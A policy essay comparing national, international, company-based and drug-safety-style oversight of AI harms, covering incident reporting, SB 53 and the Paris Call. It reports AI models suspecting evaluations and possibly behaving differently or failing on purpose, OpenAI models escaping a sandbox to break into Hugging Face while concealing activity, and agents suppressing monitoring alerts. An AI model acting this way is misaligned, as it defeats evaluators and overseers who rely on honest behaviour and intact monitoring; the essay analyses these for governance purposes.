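Tests before release don't show how a system behaves in use. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would with real users, so a good result is weaker evidence than it looks. Defenders can reply that this matters less for tests of what a model can do, since succeeding at a task shows that the model is capable of it, although a model could also fail on purpose. They can add that national bodies are free to test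 again after release, and the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department order a new assessment after an incident. Retesting helps with faults in the model but not with local conditions such as Michigan's late blood counts.

The second weakness is that national priorities can shift with politics. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to share their safety-test results with the government. President Trump revoked the order on the day he returned to office in January 2025, and that June the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute as CAISI and put more weight on American competitiveness. Britain's institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025, and the government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A change like that could deprive a city of a possible source of national expertise on biased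 hiring software, the subject of New York City's audit law, without the city having any say.

The usual reply is to establish the institute by statute, as the June draft would have done for CAISI. A statute makes the institute harder to abolish, but its budget and priorities can still change. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model. The Secretary must consult the department's head of AI security but doesn't need that official's agreement. If the Secretary declined to act, no other part of the federal government could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk.

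This is a reason to keep more than one overseer. Suppose a national body would miss a particular fault one time in five, and a state body one time in two. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss it only one time in ten. The real gain would be smaller because both would often rely on the same company's records, but preemption would eliminate it on the matters it covers. Preemption would also cut off a source of ideas. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the states as laboratories whose boldest bills failed and whose more modest ones became law, and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors could draw on California's incident definition.

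The most practical objection is that the federal government has little information for overseeing AI, because no federal law places a general duty on developers or deployers to report AI incidents. Some sectors have their own rules. The road-safety regulator requires crash reports, and the FDA requires manufacturers and hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries that a medical device may have caused. Congress could extend such duties to other uses of AI, and defenders of national oversight are right that no city or state could create a single national record. But the FRONTIER Act would not extend reporting duties to the hospitals, employers and police forces that use AI, because it covers only frontier developers.

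## The case for international overseers

The American and British institutes each test models for one country, while developers offer the same model in a hundred or more. A dangerous fault in a chatbot is present wherever people use it. The country where it first does harm may have nobody able to trace the cause and no authority over the company that built the model. Outside the European Union, a government that does trace the fault has no general duty to warn other governments. For nuclear accidents, a 1986 treaty requires its members to notify each other when the effects could cross borders.

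Pooling reports could also reveal faults too rare for a small country to notice on its own. Suppose a fault seriously harms one user in a million each year. A country with 500,000 users would expect one case every two years and have about a 9% chance of seeing two or more in a given year. A doctor who sees a single case has little reason to suspect the software. A hundred countries of that size would together expect 50 cases a year. Even if only a tenth of them reached a shared record, those five similar reports about one product might be enough to start an investigation. But a country with 100 million users would expect 100 cases a year, so small countries have much more to gain from pooling than the United States.

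Small countries may also encounter faults that the developer never tested for. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a UN-backed scientific panel found that models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. A company that tests mainly in English could easily miss these faults. Barbados might see one first and have no way to find out whether other islands had seen it too.

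### How the OECD's monitor works

The nearest thing to a worldwide record is the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, the news-based tool that turned up only a handful of chatbot self-harm cases. As the OECD describes it, software does the work in five steps:

1. A news service, Event Registry, groups articles about the same happening into an "event" and tags it by topic. The monitor picks out events with tags such as machine learning, facial recognition or self-driving car, about 1,000 a day.
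2. A small language model discards events that look irrelevant from their summaries. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. The models sort the individual articles in the same way, and the majority decides. If two of an event's three articles describe a hazard, the event becomes a hazard.
4. Another model writes a title and summary and fills in details such as the country, the type of harm and its severity. It uses three articles from different outlets, chosen by how highly the outlets rank in their own countries.
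5. The system compares the new entry with the ten most similar ones already in the monitor and merges any that match.

The OECD's description puts the result at about 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another.

The process runs daily on events one to four days old, and the system is likely to record a later article as a separate event. This makes it harder to attribute harms, because good evidence about the cause of a harm usually comes late. For instance, researchers published the Houston sepsis figures in 2024, about alerts that had failed to sound in 2023.

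OECD's *Event Registry data* reports accuracy tests of the software that the monitor used until November 2024. The software recognised 90% of the incidents in a set of test sentences but identified the type of harm correctly only 57% of the time. The test included only incidents that a journalist had already described, so the 90% doesn't account for harms that no newspaper covered. The OECD says the monitor probably holds only a subset of all incidents.

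Some places are almost missing from that subset. Nearly a fifth of the world's people live in Africa, but according to a post by the AI Incident Database, African countries accounted for about 1.3% of the incidents in the OECD's monitor between February 2020 and July 2026, and about 4.2% of those in the database's own collection. Lower use of AI must explain some of the gap, but nobody can say how much without exposure figures. The monitor also draws on English-language articles, according to the OECD's note, and most of the African cases recorded are deepfakes, scams and other harms involving information. The failure of a diagnostic tool in a rural clinic is unlikely to be recorded.

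Trends in the monitor are hard to interpret for a similar reason. The OECD working paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the reports into 14 themes and finds that some take a growing share of coverage while others decline. A theme can decline because the harm has become rarer or because editors have lost interest.

The monitor also can't include anything held in confidence, such as a company's logs, a hospital's records or an intelligence report. In early 2025 the OECD released a common reporting framework, a standard set of facts to record about each incident, and it is developing a way for people to submit incidents directly. It also plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions. Direct submissions would help with harms that the press ignored, but governments and companies are unlikely to put secrets into an open system.

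### Proposals for warning other countries

The Future Society, an AI governance think tank, proposed a system for sharing such information in a May 2026 report. Governments, international organisations and the leading AI companies would jointly detect, prepare for and respond to incidents. The system would be spread across countries, with common reporting formats, secure channels and early warnings. *The Case for Cross-Border AI Incident Infrastructure*, a notice from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, with which one of the report's authors is affiliated, quotes the report's premise: "The damage produced by general-purpose AI systems does not respect borders".

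The Future Society added in October that governments also need to be able to detect and respond to incidents at home. The two proposals depend on each other, since an incident can be reported through a secure channel only if someone has detected it. An earlier report by the think tank (The Future Society, 2026) found that the capacity to respond existed only on paper and that enforcement was largely absent.

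A warning system also needs a rule for deciding which incidents to pass on. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria, applied in order. Incidents marked "escalate" call for international coordination, those marked "alert" call for sharing information or offering help, and the rest are marked "discard". The paper tries the criteria on ten documented incidents, including one involving Grok, xAI's chatbot. Thousands of users, acting separately, had Grok make sexualised images of real people, including minors, without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 images an hour.

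| Criterion | Test | The Grok images |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Causation | AI was a causal factor | Met, since AI made the images |
| 2. Scope | No exclusion applies, such as one for military use | Met |
| 3. Immediate escalation | AI helped with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, someone stole a model's weights, or the developer lost control | Not met |
| 4. Pattern | The incident shares a root cause with other recent ones | Met, so the images count together |
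| 5. Harm | The harm is of a recognised kind and reaches level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale | Met, but only for the images taken together |
| 6. Spread | Containing it takes more than one country | Met |
| 7. Irreversibility | Permanent damage in one country affects others | Not needed for the result |
| 8. Near miss | A narrow escape exposed a fault that affects other systems or countries | Not needed for the result |

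The fourth criterion determines whether the case escalates. Assessors might rate a single image at level 2 or 3, too low to escalate. When assessors treat the images as one case, Gomez and colleagues put the harm at level 4 or 5, which is high enough to escalate. California's SB 53, by contrast, has no provision for adding small harms together.

The Grok result is open to question. Gomez and colleagues report that when they applied the scale's numerical descriptions strictly, the images did not reach level 4 in any category of harm. The images scored level 3 in several categories, but the method has no way to combine those scores. An assessor who followed the numerical descriptions would probably have issued an alert instead. The scale was not designed to measure distress or loss of dignity.

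### What the criteria would miss

The criteria worked well on sudden, severe events with a clear chain of cause, such as a cyber-espionage campaign in which Chinese-linked hackers used Anthropic's Claude. They worked badly on continuous harm. By OpenAI's figures from 2025, about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Such harm has no starting date and is always present in many countries, so it always meets the test for spread. An office would always be on alert if it applied that test literally, and would miss the harm if it ignored the test.

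Gomez and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from banking, where firms track fraud losses and raise an alarm when the losses exceed a set limit. An AI office would watch for an abnormal rise in the rate of harm. Companies would have to agree on what to measure and report it continuously. At present they publish occasional studies that use different definitions.

Other cases were excluded at the first step. Indian authorities disrupted an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, but the case did not meet the criteria because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. Excluding it is awkward, because another country might hold the evidence that would settle the question. A school shooting by a ChatGPT user was also excluded, because the chatbot had not caused the attack. OpenAI's systems had flagged violent conversations before the shooting, but OpenAI allegedly did not alert the authorities.

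Even a good criterion is no use if nobody has the data to apply it. Spotting a pattern across several companies' products requires combining records that the companies keep separate. Those records would not have helped detect some state-run influence campaigns, because the campaigns left no trace in any developer's systems (Gomez and Machado, *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*). Intelligence agencies and journalists found them.

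The tests are limited because Gomez and colleagues wrote the criteria, chose the ten incidents and made the judgments themselves. They acknowledge that other assessors might have decided differently.

### What governments agreed in late 2026

Governments took up parts of this agenda on November 9, 2026, when President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full text. The third commitment covers information sharing, incident reporting and early warning, and it describes rapid alert systems as essential.

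The detailed provisions are weaker. The signatories "recognize the value" of classifying incidents in the same way and of sharing timely information about serious ones. As for a permanent arrangement, they see value only in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They mention serious cyber incidents, losses of control over AI and other warning signs of serious harm, so a hospital alarm that misses patients would almost certainly not qualify.

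*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) listed six countries and ten companies as signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Dutch text lists nine governments, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and by November 23 Macron was claiming 18 heads of state and government. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign, nor did China, Google or Meta. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration was too weak.

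On the same day that Macron gave the higher figure, the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks. The framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models and help for countries that cannot do this alone. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries could learn from one another. So far, this is a request to governments, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December. The summit's own declaration mostly urged investment in AI capacity in poorer countries.

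### Data that nobody has to send

The main objection to international overseers is that few of them, apart from the European Union, can compel anyone to disclose information. The OECD can't order a company to hand over its logs, and the UN can't order a government to admit that a model developed in its country has a dangerous fault. A country that sends no reports may have had no incidents, may not have looked for them, or may have decided not to report them. The governments with the most to report are those of the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based, and neither signed the Paris Call.

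Chatham House (2026), the London policy institute, concludes that the economic and political interests around AI make international coordination "close to impossible" for now. In a paper on emergency response, Mengesha offers one explanation, which is that each party invests too little in shared defences because whoever pays for them bears the whole cost while everyone shares the benefits.

Supporters can reply that states already accept duties to report, even though no one can force them to comply. Under the International Health Regulations, governments must notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox, SARS or a new type of influenza in people. National agencies also send drug-safety reports to a database that the organisation set up, and food-safety warnings to an international network. These arrangements survive partly because every country wants to receive warnings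 from the others.

The comparison with disease has a weakness, because harm from AI may be harder to trace to its source. China said little about SARS for months after the first cases in late 2002, but it could no longer hide the outbreak once patients fell ill abroad. A model's fault will also do harm abroad, but doctors there may see a patient in crisis without connecting the case to the software.

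Another reply is that much of the preparation can go ahead without a treaty. Chatham House points out that existing organisations can adopt emergency procedures under their own mandates. The UN's office for digital technology could write a protocol for AI incidents that cross borders, and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI. Governments would have somewhere to send warnings, though no obligation to do so, and could argue about enforcement later.

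The best answer to the objection is that countries can use access to their markets as leverage. Macron argued in a message to the Bridgetown summit that companies should have to accept the Paris principles before they could sell. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants governments to be able to cut off a model in an emergency: "It has to be a condition of the sale". A developer would lose almost no revenue by leaving Barbados, which has fewer than 300,000 people, but it could not so easily leave a large bloc. The Future Society counts thirty countries, plus the European Union, that have endorsed a separate Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. Acting together, they could require incident data from American and Chinese companies whether or not Washington and Beijing agreed. They would first have to create a reporting duty, because the Paris text does not specify which incidents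 a company must disclose, or by when.

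## The view that companies, not governments, hold the knowledge

Companies supplied many of the usage figures in the cases so far. OpenAI counted the ChatGPT users who showed signs of psychosis or suicidal thoughts, Waymo announced its own mileage, and Epic counted the health care organisations that still ran its first sepsis model. Supporters of a fourth view on oversight think this is almost unavoidable, because developers hold the designs, the test results and the logs of what a model did, while deployers hold the records of how their staff used it. In their view, a government at any level knows little beyond what these companies tell it or what it can make them hand over, so the level of government matters less than what the law makes companies disclose and who can check it.

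Some of this knowledge can only start inside a company. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI announced that its unreleased model Astra had reached a critical threshold in the company's safety rules because it might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some internal work on the model. A city, a federal agency or the UN could have learned of this risk only from OpenAI or by testing the model with its permission.

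### Trust but verify

California has built its law on this view. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have required the leading developers to undergo yearly outside audits and to be able to shut their models down. Newsom then convened experts, who wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) and described their approach as "trust but verify". Wiener's next bill, SB 53, dropped the mandatory audits. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

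In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment guide to carrying out such laws, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain that AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in the wrong policy, but waiting for evidence may leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 therefore makes companies produce evidence. Because companies have much of the technical expertise, the state trusts them to design their own safety practices. Public bodies then verify what they claim. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* similarly describes disclosure as the "information infrastructure" for later policy.

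SB 53 relies more on trust than on verification. A California State Assembly committee analysis noted that the bill set no particular standards and required developers only to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. The law holds companies to the commitments they publish, but Brad Carson's group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that nobody systematically checks whether companies keep those commitments. ARI expected enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

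A law like this may also encourage companies to promise less, since a company that makes fewer commitments has fewer to break. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development as they approached certain danger points. Competition could explain these changes as easily as SB 53 could, but nothing in the law's approach prevents them.

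### What the state laws require

Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* summarises what SB 53 requires developers to publish, and the law firm O'Melveny covers the confidential reports on internal use. The incident deadlines come from the statute, as reproduced in the legal database CounselStack. "Large" developers have annual revenue above $500 million. The last row covers New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives the deadline the governor's office announced when she signed it.

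| Law | What the developer must report | Who receives it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | How it identifies and manages catastrophic risks (large developers only) | The public | Every year |
| SB 53 | A model's abilities, intended uses, limits and risk assessments | The public | Before releasing a new or substantially changed model |
| SB 53 | Its assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally (large developers only) | California's Office of Emergency Services | At regular intervals |
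| SB 53 | A critical safety incident | California's Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery |
| SB 53 | A critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The police or another suitable authority | Within 24 hours |
| RAISE Act | A critical safety incident, as California defines it | New York State | Within 72 hours |

Illinois has followed with S.B. 315. CSIS cites it, along with the California and New York laws, as a sign of growing agreement that developers should write and publish safety frameworks. Singer and colleagues count it among the laws that SB 53 inspired.

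The confidential reports on internal use can give California's emergency office design knowledge that the national government lacks. They cover how a company uses its own models, including models it may never release. No federal law requires developers to give Washington the same information, and CAISI, the federal testing centre, sees what companies choose to show it. California gained this access by passing a law and did not first need more experts than Washington.

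A government still needs people who can interpret the information it receives, and companies want to hire the same people. After finishing work on the Carnegie guide, one of its writers, Michael Chen, went to California's Office of Emergency Services. Another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, went to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who had advised on the guide, went to OpenAI.

The level of government still matters somewhat. Many of the leading developers are based in California and could not easily leave, whereas a county that copied SB 53 would have trouble enforcing it. The three state laws also cover only frontier models, which leaves out tools such as Epic's sepsis alarm, although the EU's law puts a reporting duty on providers of many such systems. The records that would matter most in a case like Houston's stay with the deployers.

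### Who noticed the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal evaluation gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The models were not deployed, but the incident is a fair test of how much companies know, because OpenAI had built the models, designed the evaluation and held the logs. With a deployed product, customers would have held much of the evidence.

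According to KQED, Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and published an account on July 16, days before OpenAI connected the incident to its own testing. OpenAI announced its part on July 21. By its own account, OpenAI learned that it had lost control of the models only when Hugging Face told it about the intrusion. That account appears in the California Attorney General's later lawsuit, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which also alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed warning signs in the preceding weeks.

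OpenAI therefore had the records but needed Hugging Face, the victim, to detect the harm. Hugging Face could see that something had broken in, but only OpenAI could match the intrusion to its own evaluation.

Developers may also find their own records harder to rely on. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test. In October OpenAI reported that AI agents it was using internally, which are systems that carry out tasks with little human direction, had been able to suppress monitoring alerts.

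### Why California's law did not apply

An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to file a report. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the event "did not meet the threshold", the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported.

OpenAI lost control of its models, but the law counts that as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. There were no reports of either, or of damage on the scale of a catastrophe. Whether the incident qualified because of deception is less clear, since outside investigators found that the models had concealed some of their activity. The law's definition, as quoted by Sidhu and colleagues, excludes deception in an evaluation designed to bring it out. KQED takes that exception to cover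 OpenAI's test, but this is debatable because the test was meant to measure hacking ability, not deception. Even if the exception doesn't apply, the law would have required a report only if the deception had materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. The company makes that judgment first, as it does under New York City's law on hiring tools.

A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services defended the threshold to Mission Local, saying that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is reasonable, because an office that received reports of every minor fault could easily overlook the serious ones. But Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the hearing, said that none of the companies had met the law's thresholds when it passed and that it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

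Several states had to ask OpenAI for the facts afterwards. Their letter of August 4, the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), requested records of the company's evaluations and of any earlier unauthorised access by its models.

### What the Attorney General alleges

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September, subpoenaed OpenAI on September 30 and sued the company on November 16. The lawsuit relies on the state's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, not on SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring.

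The California Attorney General's office says OpenAI admitted that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The state also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and that it answered subpoenas mostly with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

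The figure of 80 has the weaknesses of any raw count, but it is more information than Congress had obtained. By September, members of Congress had demanded key records from OpenAI "to little avail", in Mission Local's words.

OpenAI disputes the state's account. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single out one company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions. The company also said it would keep sharing information with Bonta's office. The case was weeks old in early December, and the state's claims remain allegations.

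Part of OpenAI's reply is persuasive. Anthropic and Meta have also publicised incidents, and if a state sues mainly the companies that disclose, others may keep quiet. Requiring every developer to disclose incidents would lessen that problem. Voluntary disclosure also leaves gaps. Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to an earlier, undisclosed incident in May involving a German website.

The independent reports also had limits. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, could examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. They agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. OpenAI gave the investigators unusual access but decided which questions they could answer. Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident, though nobody can now test that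 claim.

### How often companies find problems first

Hugging Face's experience is only one case. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, looked at 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, after removing scams, deliberate misuse and other cases that didn't fit their question. Internal monitoring found 24 of the incidents, or 5%. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits revealed the other 456.

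Companies almost certainly find a larger share of incidents themselves than the database shows, because it depends on public reports. A company that catches a fault early and fixes it usually creates no news story, and so no entry, a problem Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose companies find 500 of 1,000 incidents and 2% of those become public, while outsiders find the other 500 and 38% of those become public. The database would then contain 10 incidents found by companies and 190 found by outsiders, so the companies' share would appear to be 5% when it was really 50%. The rates in this example are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

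They also found that companies had at least partly complied with the EU's rules on monitoring products after release in 87.5% of the internally detected incidents, against 5.3% of the others. That comparison is partly circular because the coding treated the way an incident came to light as evidence of monitoring, which gave incidents caught by internal monitoring an advantage.

A study by Sidhu and colleagues avoids the bias towards public cases. It covers production incidents, meaning faults in the live service, at generative-AI cloud services, which run AI models for other companies. People raised 38.3% of the incidents, and automated monitors raised the other 62% or so. Some of those people may have been the providers' own engineers, so companies could have found even more of the faults themselves.

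The 62% and the 5% measure different things, however. A cloud fault often shows up on the provider's own machines as failed or slow requests, but harm to a person may not show up there, as with the patients whom Epic's sepsis alarm missed. Sidhu and colleagues add that warning signs may be spread among cloud providers, partner companies and the makers of apps built on a model, so no single company sees them all. Some widespread harms come to light only when the people affected report them. Even an honest and diligent developer would therefore need outside information. Companies are also not always forthcoming, as the robotaxi operator Cruise's dealings with regulators showed.

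### California's proposed changes

On November 18, two days after Bonta sued, Newsom's administration published recommendations for relying less on companies' own promises. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists the main proposals:

- The state, rather than companies, would set baseline safety standards.
- Companies would need independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment.
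- They would have to report more kinds of safety incident.
- They would need verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- The state could limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors.

Two recently signed laws provide some of the means for checking. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Singer and colleagues also want California to build its capacity to evaluate models and to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but has called for a stronger SB 53 since the incident.

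A wider reporting rule would not have revealed the Hugging Face intrusion any sooner. OpenAI says it didn't know about the intrusion until Hugging Face contacted it, and under a 15-day deadline a report to the state could have arrived after the public announcement on July 21. The rule would be more useful for the dozens of incidents that OpenAI allegedly kept to itself. Independent testing could go further, because an auditor might find weak monitoring before anything went wrong, as long as the company didn't choose which dates and questions the auditor could examine.

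Congress could stop much of this by passing the FRONTIER Act, which, as introduced in July, would bar new state requirements for incident reports and outside audits of catastrophic risk.

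## Can people on the spot tell that the product caused the harm? Evidence from drug safety

In July 2026, Hugging Face's staff could see that something had broken into their systems, but they could not tell that OpenAI's models had done it. The case for local oversight assumes that people near a harm can usually recognise its cause. Doctors and patients face the same problem with medicines, because an illness that follows a new prescription may have been caused by the drug or may have happened anyway. Governments have collected their reports of suspected side effects for about sixty years, and these are fairly good evidence of what people on the spot notice, report and miss.

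### From the bedside to Uppsala

In France, health professionals must report any suspected adverse drug reaction, meaning harm from a medicine, and patients may report one too. Each report goes to one of 31 regional centres, all in university hospitals. A clinical pharmacologist there judges how likely it is that the drug caused the harm before the case enters the national database, which the French medicines agency runs. *Serious Neurological Adverse Events of Ceftriaxone*, which uses that database, gives a total of about 40,000 reports a year.

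The pharmacologists use a fixed set of criteria. *Pharmacovigilance Bibliometrics* lists three on timing, four on the patient's symptoms and one on the published literature. The timing criteria are whether the illness began at a plausible interval after the first dose, whether it eased when the patient stopped the drug, and whether it came back when the patient took the drug again. A rash can meet all three, but a heart attack usually can't, because stopping the drug doesn't undo it and nobody would repeat the dose to see whether it caused another.

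Britain and the United States leave out the regional step, so no regional centre has to judge the cause before a report reaches the national agency. *Pharmacovigilance in perspective* describes how British doctors and patients send "Yellow Cards" to the national medicines agency. American reports go to the FDA, either directly or through the manufacturer.

National agencies then share their reports with the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, which runs the VigiBase database for the World Health Organization (WHO). VigiBase held 42.4 million reports from more than 160 countries at the end of 2025, according to *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems* (Panajotovikj and Mestres, 2026). Excluding reports on COVID-19 vaccines, only 1.6% came from the WHO's African region. Africa is also nearly absent from the AI incident databases, so the gap is not specific to AI.

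### Do regional centres get better reports?

A regional centre might improve the evidence because its staff can telephone the doctor who sent in a thin report. Bergvall, Norén and Lindquist (2013), in *vigiGrade*, devised a score for how complete a report is. Every report starts at 1. It loses half its score if nobody recorded how long after the first dose the reaction began. It loses 30% for each gap among the patient's age and sex, the reason for the treatment and the outcome, and 10% for lesser gaps such as the dose. The losses multiply, so a report with no onset time and no age scores

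1 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35

Bergvall and colleagues call a report well documented if it scores above 0.8. Only 13% of the 3.3 million reports that reached Uppsala between January 2007 and January 2012 did. The share was 65% in Italy and above 50% in Tunisia, Spain, Portugal, Croatia and Denmark. They say the best countries contact doctors or patients when a report lacks detail. Regional centres do this in Italy, Spain and Norway, and the national centre does it in Croatia. France was not above 50% despite its 31 centres, though some details may have been lost between the French database and Uppsala.

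Follow-up seems to matter more than which level of government does it. When French assessors went back over 240 reports that patients had sent in between 2011 and 2015, the average number of key facts per report rose from 11 to 15 out of 16. A central office, though further from patients, can compare countries. In 2011 the Uppsala centre noticed that American reports had suddenly become less complete and traced the drop to a coding error, missed by the FDA, that had erased every patient's age.

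Direct comparisons of the French, British and American systems are scarce. Dedefo, Kassie and colleagues (2025), in *Completeness of spontaneously reported adverse drug reactions in 4 databases*, examined about 290,000 reports on diabetes drugs. Every available field was complete in 30% of American and Canadian reports, 40% of British ones and 51% of Danish ones. But the American and Canadian records had seven fields, while the British and Danish had five. If reporters filled each field 84% of the time, about 42% of five-field reports and 30% of seven-field reports would be complete, so the number of fields alone could explain the gap between Britain and the United States. Patients' ages, a fairer comparison, were missing from 49% of American reports and 26% of British ones.

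Report counts are less informative. In *Regional Centers of Pharmacovigilance*, Mazé and Bégaud (1998) compared the French centres' report counts for three drug reactions that had led regulators to act. The counts differed greatly between centres. Mazé and Bégaud took this as a sign that the centres complement each other, but it could equally mean that some centres were missing cases.

France's network also failed notoriously in the case of Mediator, a diabetes drug that many doctors prescribed for weight loss. The national agency left it on the market for years despite numerous reports of severe harm, even though several other countries had stopped its sale. The French government later replaced the agency. Irène Frachon, a lung specialist in Brest, did much to build the case against the drug. Her suspicion began with individual patients, but the evidence came from comparing people who had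 unexplained heart-valve leaks with similar people who didn't.

According to *Pharmacovigilance* (2015), from the independent French medical publisher Prescrire, in 28% of the cases where a patient had died, a company's report left it unclear whether the drug had played any part.

### Most cases never arrive

Recognising a harm does little to help an overseer if nobody reports it. Hazell and Shakir's *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers had searched intensively for drug reactions and then checked how many had reached the official reporting system. In the median study, 94% had not reached it. The middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%. Sixty reports would represent 1,000 reactions at the median rate of under-reporting, about 330 at the lower rate, and 3,000 at the higher one.

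Doctors reported serious reactions only slightly more often than others. In 19 studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs, a median of 85% still went unreported, and hospital doctors failed to report severe reactions about as often as any others.

Reporting rates for single reactions vary more. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a condition, usually caused by a drug, in which large areas of skin detach. Only 4% of 674 episodes over six years were reported to the national programme. At one Australian hospital, 72% of 81 severe skin reactions were reported. Doctors who treat toxic epidermal necrolysis know to suspect a drug, so the Canadian figure probably reflects a failure to report much more than a failure to recognise the cause.

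French doctors have a legal duty to report drug harms, but a witness told Canada's Parliament that the duty had not raised reporting rates, according to openparliament.ca (2008). Looking for unreported cases has helped in some French regions. Prescrire's *Adverse effects* describes how regional centres in Brest, Rennes and Caen compared hospitals' own data with the reports the centres had received. A regional centre inside a hospital is well placed to make that comparison.

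Besides being low, reporting rates vary by type of harm. Barrow, Waller and Wise (2006), in *Comparison of hospital episodes with 'drug-induced' disorders*, compared British Yellow Card reports with hospital records for 20 types of reaction. The ratio of reported to recorded cases ranged from 0 to 130%, so for at least one type, doctors reported more cases than hospitals coded. No single multiplier can safely convert the number of reports into the number of harms.

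### How analysts find a signal

A signal is a pattern in pooled reports that suggests a product is causing harm and should be investigated. Analysts look for one by asking whether a complaint takes up an unusually large share of a drug's reports. Suppose a national agency holds 1,000 reports on drug X, of which 30 name a liver injury. It also holds 100,000 reports on all other drugs, of which 500 name one. The proportional reporting ratio is

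(30 ÷ 1,000) ÷ (500 ÷ 100,000) = 3% ÷ 0.5% = 6

Liver injury makes up six times as large a share of the reports on drug X as of the reports on everything else. Whether that counts as a signal depends on the threshold. Panajotovikj and Mestres require at least five reports and a 95% confidence interval wholly above 1. The interval here runs from about 4.2 to 8.6, so drug X easily meets their threshold. Drug X also meets an older, still common rule, which requires a ratio of at least 2, at least three cases and a chi-squared statistic, which measures how far the counts depart from chance, of at least 4.

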